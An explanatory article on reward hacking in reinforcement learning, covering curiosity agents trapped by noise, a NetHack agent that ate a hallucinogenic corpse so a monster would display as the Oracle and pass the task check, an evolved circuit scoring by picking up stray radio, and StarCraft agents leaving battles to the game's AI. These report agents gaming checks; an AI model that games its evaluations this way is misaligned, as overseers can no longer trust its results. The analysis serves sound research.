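Random network distillation avoids having to predict a random future by computing the bonus from the observation that the agent has just received. One network learns to reproduce the output of a second network, which has fixed random weights, for that observation. The first network's error serves as the bonus. The same observation always gives the same output, so the error on any observation falls with training, even if the observation appeared at random.

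Noise can trap curious agents by supplying too many different images. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with photographs from a standard image collection. Agents using random network distillation or inverse-dynamics features did well in the unmodified games but became trapped when this action was available.

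Surprise novelty is a related idea, in which the system stores past prediction errors in a memory and rewards the agent for unfamiliar errors instead of large ones. Static should stop earning reward once the memory contains the kind of error it causes. This requires the memory to match errors that are similar but not identical, because no two frames of static produce exactly the same error.

### Estimating how much is unpredictable

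Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own remedy keeps the prediction error but subtracts the part that more experience could not remove. Statisticians call this part aleatoric uncertainty, as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. The model has two outputs, a prediction ŝ of each pixel and an estimate σ̂² of how much that pixel varies around the prediction. The bonus is

rₜ = (1/D) · Σⱼ [ (sⱼ − ŝⱼ)² − η · σ̂ⱼ² ]

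where the sum runs over the D pixels of the next observation and η sets the weight of the correction. With η = 1 and a perfect estimate of the variance, the faulty screen in the example would pay 25 less on every visit. This leaves 2.5 on the tenth visit and 0.25 on the hundredth.

The model learns σ̂² from its own errors. A high σ̂² reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction but adds its own penalty, so it lowers the total penalty only where the errors are large. Mavor-Parker and colleagues first checked this on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary model kept giving much larger rewards for the random pairs, while theirs came to reward both kinds equally.

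They then tested agents in grid worlds with four and six rooms, where one otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random values. Agents rewarded for ordinary prediction error visited far fewer places when this action was available, but agents with the corrected bonus were almost unaffected. The corrected bonus also beat all the alternatives in the two video games with the added photographs.

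The method depends on separating the two kinds of uncertainty correctly, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge they cannot guarantee. Their variance estimates may be unreliable for observations unlike those the model has learned from, which are the ones a curious agent is supposed to seek out. If the model overestimates the variance in a new room, the agent loses the reward for exploring that room.

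### A random trap that raised the score

The same researchers found an unintended trap in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite to destroy police cars. The banks move to random positions each time the car enters or leaves a maze. An agent rewarded only for prediction error, using inverse-dynamics features, kept driving in and out of mazes while dropping dynamite, because the model could not predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode.

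This behaviour also raised the game score, because a bank sometimes reappeared on top of the car. The agent had not learned to look for banks, and it covered much less of the maze as its score rose. With the variance correction, the car visited more of the maze but scored poorly, so a researcher who judged exploration by game score would have preferred the trapped agent.

Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, later used the Bank Heist score for this purpose. Their agent with ordinary prediction error scored badly and the one with their remedy scored much better, the reverse of the earlier pattern. The two groups used different learning algorithms and features, so both results may be correct. But the score alone cannot show which of Jarrett and colleagues' agents explored more, and their maze experiments are better evidence for the remedy.

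### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues illustrate their idea with a bet on a hidden die. Someone bets on a six and loses. They could not have predicted the loss, but if they know the rules, they can infer that the die showed a number from 1 to 5. Given that information, the loss is no longer surprising, and they would learn nothing from further bets. Someone who does not know the rules cannot make this inference and might learn something by playing again.

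The method therefore measures how well the system can explain an outcome in hindsight. After each step, one network, the generator, looks at what happened and produces a summary z of the luck involved. A second network then tries to reconstruct the next observation from the previous one, the action and z. The bonus is

r = (1/λ) · (reconstruction error) + (dependence of z on the observation and action)

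where λ sets the balance between the terms. The second term stops the generator from cheating. If z could simply copy the next observation, every reconstruction would be perfect and the agent would have no reason to explore. Like Li and colleagues' treatment of SkillLuck, the method relies on a structural causal model.

To test their method, Jarrett and colleagues built a maze with markers behind four blocks and added noise in different ways. They compared the method with BYOL-Explore, the prediction-error method it builds on, and with random network distillation. None of the agents received task reward.

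| Noise in the maze | BYOL-Explore | Random network distillation | Hindsight method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reached all four markers | Reached all four markers | Reached all four markers |
| Blocks moving at random | Got little further than two markers | Explored the whole maze | Explored the whole maze |
| Random pixels added to about a quarter of frames | Did worse than with moving blocks | Did worse than with moving blocks | Did as well, after a slightly longer time |
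| Random pixels whenever the agent chose to do nothing | Became trapped at once | Did much worse | Did as well as without noise |

The last row is the hardest test, because an agent that triggers the noise at every step never gets a clear view of the maze. Jarrett and colleagues also tested both methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for being hard to explore, in a version that sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The hindsight method explored most of the rooms, while BYOL-Explore made almost no progress without game rewards. When they removed this randomness, the two methods did equally well.

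The proof that the bonus falls to zero assumes that the networks can represent the true dynamics and that training finds the best parameters. The method also needs the generator and another network to estimate the dependence term. Its results on the ten hardest Atari exploration games come from one training run per game, so they provide much weaker support than the maze results, which come from three.

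### Paying for improvement

Another approach is to reward the agent for a fall in the error instead of for the error itself. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. In the corridor example, the falls over 100 visits add up to 100 − 0.01 = 99.99 for the corridor and 50 − 25.25 = 24.75 for the screen. The agent can never get more than 25 in total from the screen, because after that the model has nothing left to learn about it.

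Hou and colleagues developed this into a method called learning-progress monitoring. The system updates its forward model at intervals. A second network, the error model g, learns to predict how large an error the previous version of the forward model would have made. The bonus is the difference

rₜ = g(oₜ, aₜ) − εₜ

where oₜ is the observation and εₜ is the logarithm of the current model's mean squared error. On pure noise, the old and new models do equally badly, so the average bonus is zero.

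The system could instead keep the old model and compare the two errors directly. But Hou and colleagues show that the difference in error from one particular earlier model can be negative even when the system has gained information. Using the expected error avoids this problem. Under their assumptions, the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and otherwise it is at least a fixed multiple of that gain. This is only a lower bound, so it does not rule out a large bonus for a small gain.

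The proof also assumes that the noise follows the same normal distribution everywhere, but a television in one room makes that room noisier than the rest. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is difficult without this assumption and rely on experiments instead. They tested the method on handwritten digits, a 3D maze and Atari games. They report that its bonus converged faster than those of earlier methods, and that its agents visited more of the maze and earned higher Atari scores. Given what happened in Bank Heist, the number of places visited is a more convincing measure of exploration than the game scores.

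A faster response to noise matters because methods that estimate uncertainty may need a lot of experience to filter it out, and the agent wastes its early exploration in the meantime. But an agent rewarded for its model's progress may abandon something learnable but difficult too soon, because it may receive no reward until the model begins to improve.

### When information is worth having

These remedies try to separate what an agent can learn from what it cannot. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) instead consider whether learning something would help the agent earn more of the task's reward. They treat noise-watching as a form of reward hacking, in which training settles on behaviour that maximises the combined task reward and bonus but earns less task reward than the agent otherwise could.

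Their framework is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP. It treats learning itself as a decision problem. The agent begins with a range of environments that it might be in, and its state is a pair (s, h), where s is its present situation and h is everything it has observed so far. The value V*(s, h) is the return that an ideal learner would expect from there. The value of the information in h is then

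V_I(s, h) = V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)

where h₀ is the history at the start, before the agent has learned anything. Hours of static make h longer, but they do not help the agent earn more, so V_I stays at zero. Searching an empty part of a maze has a positive value, because the agent can then concentrate on the rest.

A novelty bonus works well to the extent that it follows this value. The definition also excludes some things that a bonus for learning progress would reward. For example, a model could keep getting better at predicting a television that repeats a long film, but knowing the film would not help the agent find the exit. Nobody can calculate V_I for a complicated task without almost solving the task first, so designers have to use substitutes such as prediction error.

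Lidayan and colleagues therefore asked what form a substitute must take to do no lasting harm. They extended potential-based shaping, whose rewards cancel around a loop, from the agent's situation to its whole history:

F(hₜ) = γ · φ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

Here φ denotes the potential of a history, not image features as before. The guarantee also holds for meta-learning, where training searches for a good learning algorithm instead of a good policy for one environment. Any bonus of this form leaves the best learning algorithm unchanged, and no other form does so in every case.

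They tested this with a choice between two levers, one paying out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The agent had ten pulls and did not know which lever was which. The bonus counted how often it pulled whichever lever had paid out first. When they used this count directly as a reward, training produced agents that stayed with that lever even if it was the bad one and had paid out only by luck. When they used the count as the potential instead, agents learned faster than without a bonus and still reached the best strategy.

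For an ordinary learner, which trains one policy over many episodes, the potential φ must also have an upper limit and never fall during training. Within an episode, the bonuses cancel except for the potential at the start, which the policy cannot affect, and the potential at the end. A policy can therefore gain from the bonus only by raising φ. Because φ never falls and has an upper limit, eventually no policy can raise it by more than a tiny amount ε. From then on, the best policy for the combined reward is within ε of the best policy for the task.

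Lidayan and colleagues give the example of 100 levers, only one of which pays. When φ was the number of different levers tried, which can never exceed 100, their agent tried more levers early on and then settled on the right one. They also tried rewarding the variety of the last ten pulls. This reward never runs out, and the agent kept switching between the right lever and the others.

A prediction-error bonus fails in the same way at a noisy screen. Ignoring discounting, one could treat it as a potential-based bonus by making φ the running total of all past errors. This total never falls, and at the screen it has no upper limit. Lidayan and colleagues propose replacing the usual curiosity bonus with two potentials. One is the prediction error of a fixed model in the agent's current situation, which encourages the agent to go to unfamiliar places but gives no reward for staying there. The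 other is the best accuracy the learning model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples, which an agent cannot keep raising by watching static. Designers can replace the fixed model and examples, but only between episodes.

The guarantee concerns the policy that is best after enough training, and does not cover how long that takes or whether the bonus will help. Lidayan and colleagues met this limit in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. When they rewarded distance from the bottom, the car learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it would have ended the episode and the bonuses. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential removed this incentive but did not help the car learn to reach the goal, possibly because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back. A potential based on the greatest distance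 reached so far did not penalise rolling back, and the car learned to reach the goal sooner.

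## The NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal

A curiosity bonus that resists noise still rewards an agent for anything unfamiliar, and a large game contains far more unfamiliar things than an agent has time to see. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) tried a different bonus in NetHack, the dungeon game in which many agents had camped near the surface. They asked a language model which events in the game looked like progress and rewarded the agent for those. The agent became much better at NetHack. It also completed the task of finding a character called the Oracle, on which researchers had reported progress only with agents that copied expert players. But it did this by eating a hallucinogenic corpse and waiting until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle.

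### The task and its check

The Oracle usually lives between the fifth and ninth levels of the dungeon. The agent receives a reward of 50 for getting next to the Oracle and nothing for partial progress. It has to survive many fights and choose the correct one of two branches, so an agent that starts by acting at random dies long before it earns anything.

Pierluca D'Oro, who led the project with Martin Klissarov, explains the check in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*. NetHack draws its world as a grid of symbols, and the program declares the task complete if the Oracle's symbol is in a cell near the agent's. NetHack draws some 80 characters, including shopkeepers, as @, so a reader of D'Oro's post asked whether any of them would pass the check. One of the lead authors replied that the check looks for the Oracle specifically.

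This test is normally reliable because the Oracle's symbol appears only where the Oracle is. But the test uses the map as the agent sees it, and NetHack has several ways of making a character see things that are not there.

### A reward made from a language model's preferences

NetHack describes events in short messages, such as "The door opens." Klissarov and D'Oro's team began with about 10 million observations from agents trained on the game score, and drew 500,000 random pairs of messages from them. They showed each pair to the language model Llama 2, mainly in its 70-billion-parameter version. They asked it to describe what it knew about NetHack, compare the two messages and name the better one, or neither. They also asked it to prefer agents that raise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. *Motif*, a summary by the Quebec AI institute Mila,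 explains that the language model judges events instead of playing because evaluating is often easier than generating.

The judgements were not always well reasoned. In one pair, Llama 2 preferred a message about a staircase and a helmet to "It's solid stone" because a staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, even though the staircase in the message led up.

Next, the researchers trained a smaller network, the reward model, to give each message a number r that agrees with these preferences. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, set out the formula that links the numbers to the choices:

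P(message 1 is better) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

If the two numbers are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if r₁ is higher by 1, it is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the numbers to make Llama 2's choices as probable as possible, and treats "neither" as half a vote for each message.

Finally, the researchers trained a policy by reinforcement learning. They rescaled the model's numbers to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and used them as an intrinsic reward:

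r_int = r / N³ if r is above the median, and 0 otherwise

Here N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. For the Oracle task, according to the code that Klissarov and colleagues released, the policy then learned from the weighted sum

r_total = 10 · r_task + 0.1 · r_int

A point from the task therefore counts 100 times as much as a point from the messages, and the 50 points for the Oracle count as much as 5,000 points from messages.

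Dividing by N³ prevents the kind of farming that kept the boat in its lagoon. A message earns an eighth of its original reward the second time it appears and a twenty-seventh the third time, so its total reward, however often it appears, never exceeds about 1.2 times the first. Without this division, the agent got into endless loops. The reward encouraged it to interact with armour and weapons, but it had no action for using them.

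The finished reward favoured messages about opening doors, finding hidden passages, going downstairs and killing monsters, so an agent earned some reward for opening a door before it had found anything behind it. Klissarov and colleagues report that agents trained on this reward alone reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. They also behaved more as a person would expect. An agent trained on the score killed its own pet in 99.4 per cent of games, since this earns points and leaves more monsters for the agent to kill. Agents trained on the language model's reward did so in 33.4 per cent of games, although the figure varied widely between training runs.

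### From the yellow mold to the Oracle

The researchers watched the agents that were completing the Oracle task and found that they almost never went past the first level. According to D'Oro, the agent runs in circles and survives for thousands of steps until a monster called a yellow mold appears. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse, which makes it hallucinate. From then on, the game shows every monster as a random creature, often one from a distant part of the dungeon.

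The agent stays beside a monster that comes close and tries to survive, rather than attacking it as an agent normally would. In the paper's illustrated example, the monster appears at one point as a Yeti. Eventually the game shows it as the Oracle, the check finds the right symbol next to the agent, and the episode ends in success.

The agent found this sequence by trial and error during reinforcement learning. The language model only compared messages and did not suggest the sequence, but its preferences probably helped with the early steps. The messages with the highest rewards included several about killing monsters and two that offered the agent a corpse to eat. An agent that habitually kills and eats what it meets will eventually eat a yellow mold, even if it has never received any reward from the task.

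D'Oro calls the behaviour wireheading, which means interfering with the signal that determines an agent's reward instead of achieving what the signal is supposed to measure. Like the office-cleaning robot that disables its vision, the NetHack agent changes what it sees rather than the world. Unlike the robot, it needs one particular false observation and has to wait for it to occur by chance.

### Repeating the draw

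The agent could not make a yellow mold appear or choose which creature the game would show. But it could eat the corpse, survive, and stay next to a monster while the pictures changed, which gave it some control over how many times the game picked a creature at random.

The same reader doubted that this would be enough. NetHack has about 385 types of monster, so a hallucinating character has a poor chance of seeing the Oracle on any one turn. If p is the chance that a single draw shows the Oracle, the chance of seeing it at least once in n draws is

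1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1/385, this gives:

| Number of draws | Chance of seeing the Oracle at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 137 | 30% |
| 200 | 41% |
| 500 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 93% |

These figures are only illustrative. They are calculated for one monster next to the agent, with every type equally likely and each draw independent of the last. The game can also show imaginary creatures, which would lower p slightly.

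The reader pointed out that spending 137 turns next to a hostile monster would kill most beginners' characters. Staying next to a pet would be safer, but a pet moves faster than the player and wanders off, and the hallucination lasts only about 200 turns.

The objection led one of the lead authors to look more closely at the agent's behaviour. The agent had found that pressing Enter makes the game redraw the hallucinated creatures without any game time passing, so the monster cannot attack and the hallucination does not wear off. The agent can stand next to the monster and press Enter until the Oracle appears.

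Randomness limits the agent less here than in SkillLuck, where it gets a single coin toss per episode. The Oracle check needs only one favourable draw, and the agent can keep trying. It can't influence any single result, but a thousand presses make success close to certain. The arrival of the yellow mold is harder to control, because the agent can't hurry it and has to stay alive in the meantime.

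### How often it worked

According to D'Oro, agents trained on the sum of the two rewards completed the task 30 per cent of the time, while agents trained on either reward alone never did. The researchers also tried three novelty bonuses: random network distillation and two later methods, NovelD and E3B, which also consider what the agent has already seen in the current episode. None made meaningful progress, even when combined with the task reward. Zheng and colleagues explain that agents trained with such bonuses start without knowledge of the game and have to discover what a language model could have supplied, which takes too long in a game as complex as NetHack.

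Dharna and colleagues give the success rate as 40 per cent instead of 30. Neither account explains the difference, and the published paper's abstract gives no rate. The two figures may come from different runs or different points in training, and could be checked against the average returns that Klissarov and colleagues released from their separate runs. More importantly, the rate measures how often the agent satisfied the check. Very few of those successes can have been visits to the Oracle, since these agents almost never left the first level.

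### Closing the hallucination route

The researchers then made a second version of the task, called oracle-sober, in which the agent must be next to the Oracle and not hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards could still solve it, though less often than the original. Agents trained on the language model's reward alone did slightly better than those trained with the other methods.

The agents in the original task had therefore earned the reward in an easier way, even though the same method could train agents to make the journey. Klissarov and D'Oro's team thought naming the Oracle in the prompt might raise the success rate further, because the language model could then encourage the agent to take the right branch of the dungeon.

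The added condition removes this exploit but not its cause, because the check still relies on what the agent sees. If the check read the Oracle's actual position from the game's internal record, it would not need to list the conditions under which the display is wrong. The released code includes both versions of the task, and a success rate on the original is hard to interpret unless someone has also watched the agent play.

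### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and D'Oro's team named the phenomenon misalignment by composition. Mila defines it as misaligned behaviour that results from optimising a combination of rewards, each of which leads to aligned behaviour on its own. An agent trained on the task reward alone learned nothing and did no harm, and one trained on the language model's reward alone played sensibly. The exploit appeared only when the researchers added the two rewards together. D'Oro suspects the same could happen to chatbots, since developers often train them on combinations of rewards that may conflict.

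Combining two rewards can create an incentive that neither creates alone. For example, a courier robot might get one reward for delivering parcels and another for saving its battery. Careful delivery earns 10 points from the first and 0 from the second, while staying parked earns 0 and 10. Throwing the parcels from the depot door towards the nearest houses earns 7 from each. Throwing isn't the best choice under either reward alone, but it has the highest total, with 14 points against 10 for each alternative.

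The Oracle task is different because the task reward alone gave the full 50 points for a hallucinated Oracle. An agent trained only on that reward had the same incentive to hallucinate, but it played too poorly to survive long enough to discover this. It behaved well because it was incompetent, which D'Oro acknowledges when he describes the two separate agents as "either an incompetent or a competent one".

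A simpler explanation is therefore that the check had always been flawed and Motif produced the first agents that could find the flaw. Several results support this. The novelty methods also combined an intrinsic reward with the task reward, but their agents did not learn the exploit, so combining rewards is not enough to cause it. With the check repaired, the same combination of rewards as before led agents to the real Oracle, so the exploit depended on the flaw. Agents also completed the original task much more consistently when the preferences came from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than when they came from the 7- or 13-billion-parameter versions. Dharna and colleagues also favour this explanation, and report that Motif's developers had speculated that their reward made the search more powerful and so exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game.

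The agent's success with a reworded prompt does not fit so easily. The researchers changed the wording of the language model's prompt but kept its meaning almost the same. For instance, the new version called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked the model to comment on its uncertainty. With this prompt and the original check still in place, the agent learned to go down through the dungeon and find the Oracle. Agents trained on the game score performed about equally well with either prompt, so a difference in general ability is unlikely to be the reason.

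The content of the added reward thus seems to have influenced which of two routes to reward the agent found. This is a weaker claim than misalignment by composition, since the flawed check created the incentive and the language model's reward only steered the search towards or away from the exploit. It still matters in practice because, as D'Oro notes, engineers could hardly have predicted the agent's behaviour from the wording of the prompt. To separate the two explanations further, one could take an agent that has learned to hallucinate and continue training it on the task reward alone. If it kept hallucinating, the combination of rewards would have been necessary only for discovering the exploit.

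Greater ability does not always lead an agent towards an exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that OpenAI trained to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. OpenAI first trained a model to imitate human players from online videos, then improved it with reinforcement learning. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory although the player has not made it. The reward function counted this as obtaining the item, and the agent learned to collect phantom crafting tables. These tables were useless, so the agent could not go on to make even a wooden pickaxe.

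Agents that started from a model trained only on the first few minutes of human games did not fall into this trap. The researchers attribute this to the agents' stronger tendency to make basic tools properly. Once an agent can craft real tools and earn the larger rewards that depend on them, a phantom table loses it more reward than it gains. The NetHack agent had no such reason to give up its exploit, because a hallucinated Oracle earned as much reward as the real one and ended the episode.

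## Systems that let something else in the environment do the work

The hallucinating NetHack agent never met the Oracle. In two other cases, the scored event did happen, but something other than the system in training caused it. A circuit produced a signal close to the right frequency because it was picking up radio waves from nearby computers. A StarCraft team won battles because the game's own program had taken over the fighting.

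### An oscillator without capacitors

The circuit came from hardware evolution, which designs electronics by trial and error on real components. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of designs encoded as strings of numbers. It builds and scores each design, then combines and randomly alters the strings to make a new generation, favoring those that scored well. Unlike a reinforcement-learning agent, a circuit does not learn from its own rewards. But the score steers the search as a reward would, so flaws in the score have similar effects to flaws in a reward.

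Paul Layzell built a board for such experiments at the University of Sussex. Researchers had relied on commercial reconfigurable chips, but Layzell (1998) noted in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* that test equipment could reach only a small region of these. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) reports that his board has about 1,500 electronic switches, which connect plug-in components as the algorithm specifies. A computer can set all the switches in less than a millisecond.

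Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Ordinary oscillators get their timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so manufacturers generally add them outside it, which adds expense. The experiment therefore aimed to evolve a 25 kHz (25,000 cycles per second) oscillator using ten transistors and no capacitors.

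The score had three parts, which measured the strength of the signal, its steadiness and its closeness to the target frequency:

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the amplitude of the output and f its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart. The lowest and highest frequencies among the samples are f_min and f_max, so their ratio is 1 for a perfectly steady signal. The constant k converts frequency to volts. The 20 samples cover 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at 25 kHz.

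A circuit with a frequency of 60 Hz or less earned only *a*. Layzell chose this limit so that hum from the mains supply, which is 50 Hz in the UK, would not count as oscillation.

He rewarded amplitude, even if the output was only noise, so that the algorithm had something to improve from the start. Transistors oscillate only under precise conditions that a random design is extremely unlikely to meet, as preliminary experiments that rewarded only oscillation had confirmed.

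Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 per cent of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

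The metal tracks on the board acted as an aerial. They led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms, so even a very faint signal could affect the circuit. Many of the circuits that did not oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when a hand came near the board. Layzell told Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) that he reacted with "a mixture of respect and humor".

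### Why the radio scored well

A converter between the board and the computer turned the signal's frequency into a voltage. It gave 3 volts at the target frequency, so the second term of the formula could contribute at most 3. It registered a frequency only if the signal was stronger than 10 millivolts. The following scores are for invented circuits and assume that amplitude in the formula is also in volts.

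| Circuit | Amplitude | Frequency over 2 ms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak noise | 5 mV | None registered | 0.005 |
| Stronger noise | 20 mV | Average 20 kHz, range 5–40 kHz | 0.32 |
| Oscillator at the wrong frequency | 100 mV | Steady 10 kHz | 1.30 |
| Radio | 30 mV | Average 24.5 kHz, range 24–25 kHz | 2.85 |
| Oscillator at the target | 100 mV | Steady 25 kHz | 3.10 |

The radio scores almost as high as the finished oscillator and more than twice as high as an oscillator that still needs tuning. The genetic algorithm selected designs by rank and carried the best ones over to the next generation, so a half-developed oscillator would have had difficulty competing with a radio that appeared first.

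A radio was also easier to reach than an oscillator. A circuit that amplified noise slightly better scored slightly higher, so good amplifiers could develop gradually. Once the amplified signal exceeded 10 millivolts, the circuit could also earn points for a frequency that a computer had generated. An oscillator, by contrast, needed the right operating conditions before it produced any regular signal. The formula used only the output, so it gave the same credit for a signal whether the circuit had generated it or picked it up.

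### Removing the outside source

One way to tell the two apart is to remove the suspected source and leave the circuit unchanged. Bird and Layzell report no test with the computers switched off. In such a test, a circuit that only amplifies the computers' signals should lose its output or start amplifying something else. In another room, its score would depend on the equipment there.

Some of Layzell's earlier circuits stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to measure them, because they had been using it as a path to zero volts. One such circuit worked again in a computer simulation with a resistance in place of the oscilloscope, which confirmed that the oscilloscope had been providing this path.

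Some of the evolved oscillators ran until someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench from the mains, but when the researchers set up the circuit on the board again, it worked whether the iron was on or off. The circuit was apparently sensitive to tiny disturbances in its power supply, and it failed to start if the computer set the switches in a different order. A system that stops when a source is removed should therefore be restarted without it before anyone concludes that the system needs the source.

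A circuit that generates its own signal can also be sensitive to changes in conditions. When Bird and Layzell replaced the transistors in a working oscillator with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30 per cent, or 7.5 kHz at 25 kHz, which would make such a circuit of little use to a manufacturer.

### StarCraft agents that left the fighting to the game

Agents exploited the StarCraft benchmark with the recharging shields in a different way when its designers rewarded only the result of each battle. Jakob Foerster, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards rose in the first experiments with this reward, and the team thought training was going as planned. When they looked at the agents' behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the benchmark controlled them. The game then handed the units to its built-in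 AI, a conventional program that Foerster calls "pretty competent", which fought the battles.

The benchmark's reward for results alone, +1 for a win and −1 for a defeat, can produce the rising curve. A team that always loses averages −1. The built-in AI also commands the enemy, so after a handover the same program controls both sides. If it then wins half the battles between equal armies, the average reward rises to 0 without the agents learning to fight. These numbers are illustrative, since Foerster does not give a win rate.

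Foerster says that the behaviour maximised the reward, but leaving was probably not the best possible policy in every battle. In the benchmark's published results, the strongest algorithm won more than 95 per cent of the time in all five battles that Samvelyan and colleagues classed as easy, which would be worth more than 0.9 under the same reward. Those agents, however, trained with the shaped reward. To win, a team that earns nothing until the end has to discover how to coordinate its movements and attacks, whereas it may be able to leave the area just by moving in one direction. A team that leaves every battle early also gets little practice at fighting.

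The win rate had revealed the shield exploit, but it could not reveal this one, because the reward measured wins and the wins were real. The researchers had to check what was controlling the units.

They repaired the benchmark by changing its boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene. Dharna and colleagues point out that the researchers could instead have penalised the agents for a handover. But in the example above, where a handover is worth 0 and a certain defeat −1, a team that cannot yet fight would still do better by leaving if the penalty were below 1. Changing the boundary logic removes the source of the wins, so no one has to estimate their value.

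A StarCraft unit with no orders normally fires back when an enemy attacks it, so a team that did nothing would still fight. Samvelyan and colleagues wanted the agents to work out tactics for themselves, so they replaced the agents' standard units with copies that do not respond automatically. They left the enemy's units unchanged.

### What each test removes

A no-action baseline removes the agent's actions and keeps its surroundings, while another test keeps the agent's actions and removes the outside source. The expected results differ between systems that do the work themselves and systems that rely on something else in the environment to do it.

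| System | Normal test | System idle, source present | System active, source removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working oscillator | Signal near 25 kHz | No signal | Signal near 25 kHz |
| Evolved radio | Signal near 25 kHz for 2 ms | No signal | No signal near 25 kHz |
| Team that can fight | Usually wins | Loses | Usually wins |
| Team that leaves the area | Often wins | Loses | Loses |

The baseline does not distinguish the radio from the oscillator, or the team that leaves from the team that fights. By this measure, the radio and the StarCraft agents would get credit for the whole result, as the boat in the lagoon would, because the radio had to connect an aerial and the agents had to cross the boundary. Only the last column shows which systems needed outside help.

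### When an outside source is acceptable

Many good designs would fail the test in the last column. A radio receiver is silent when nobody is broadcasting, and many electric clocks keep time by counting the cycles of the mains supply, the same 50 Hz signal that Layzell excluded from his experiment. Clock designers can rely on this signal because electricity companies keep its frequency nearly constant. A receiver is a valid solution to a timing problem if someone guarantees the signal and the specification allows the device to use it.

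The evolved radio relied on stray emissions from the laboratory's PCs, but nobody had committed to keeping the PCs running or their emissions at a useful frequency. Keeping the PCs on would not have been enough anyway, because the radio's output fluctuated while they were running. It passed only because the test lasted 2 milliseconds. A longer test would probably have exposed it, but would not have exposed a circuit that amplified a steady 25 kHz broadcast. To rule out that circuit, the experimenters would have needed to remove the broadcast or specify in advance that the device must generate its own signal.

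The StarCraft agents had much more dependable help, because the built-in AI came with the game. Handing over the units to it could be sensible for someone who only wanted to win battles. But Samvelyan and colleagues built the benchmark to find out whether learning agents could coordinate, and they could not learn that from battles fought by another program. Guaranteed help is therefore acceptable only if the purpose does not require the system to do the work itself.

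Bird and Layzell valued the radio as a sensor that nobody had designed. They compared it with an electrochemical device that the cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask passed current through a solution in which threads of iron grew and dissolved, and increased the current when the device behaved as he wanted. In about half a day, it learned to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Like the radio, Pask's device depended on an outside signal, but detecting that signal was its task.

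Jason Lohn, who led NASA's work on evolved hardware, told Salon that some engineers accept a design they do not understand, provided it does what they need, while others insist on knowing what is inside. Accepting such a design is risky if nobody knows which conditions it needs. Lohn mentioned experiments in which researchers had accidentally powered the circuits through a faulty wire, and repairing the wire often stopped many of the most promising circuits from working.

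One remedy is to vary the conditions during evolution. Bird and Layzell note that organisms in stable surroundings can specialise, while general solutions are found only where surroundings vary a lot. In their experiment, this would mean scoring every circuit once with the computers on and once with them off. Averaging the two scores might not be enough. If the radio in the example scores 2.85 with the computers on and 0 with them off, its average is 1.43, which still beats the mistuned oscillator's 1.30. Using the lower score for each circuit would put the oscillator ahead.

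Bird and colleagues say that such constraints make circuits more robust but remove the possible advantages of unconventional designs. Evolving circuits entirely in simulation would keep out stray radio signals, unless a programmer included them, but it could also rule out good solutions. The researchers' successful oscillators did not oscillate in simulation, even with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits.

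## Policies trained on lucky outcomes and random rewards

The evolved radio scored well because of stray signals in the laboratory. A policy can similarly depend on chance during its training. The same chance events may recur in every episode until the policy has memorized them. Training may also copy episodes that ended well only by luck. In some recent experiments with language models, researchers drew the reward itself at random.

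### Atari games that never vary

The Arcade Learning Environment lets learning agents play dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console. In its original version, almost every game started in the same state each time and responded to the same moves in the same way. If the player repeated the same moves, even an enemy that seemed to appear at random would appear at the same moment. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain that an agent could therefore score well with an open-loop policy, a fixed sequence of actions that ignores the screen, rather than a closed-loop policy, which chooses each action in response to what it observes.

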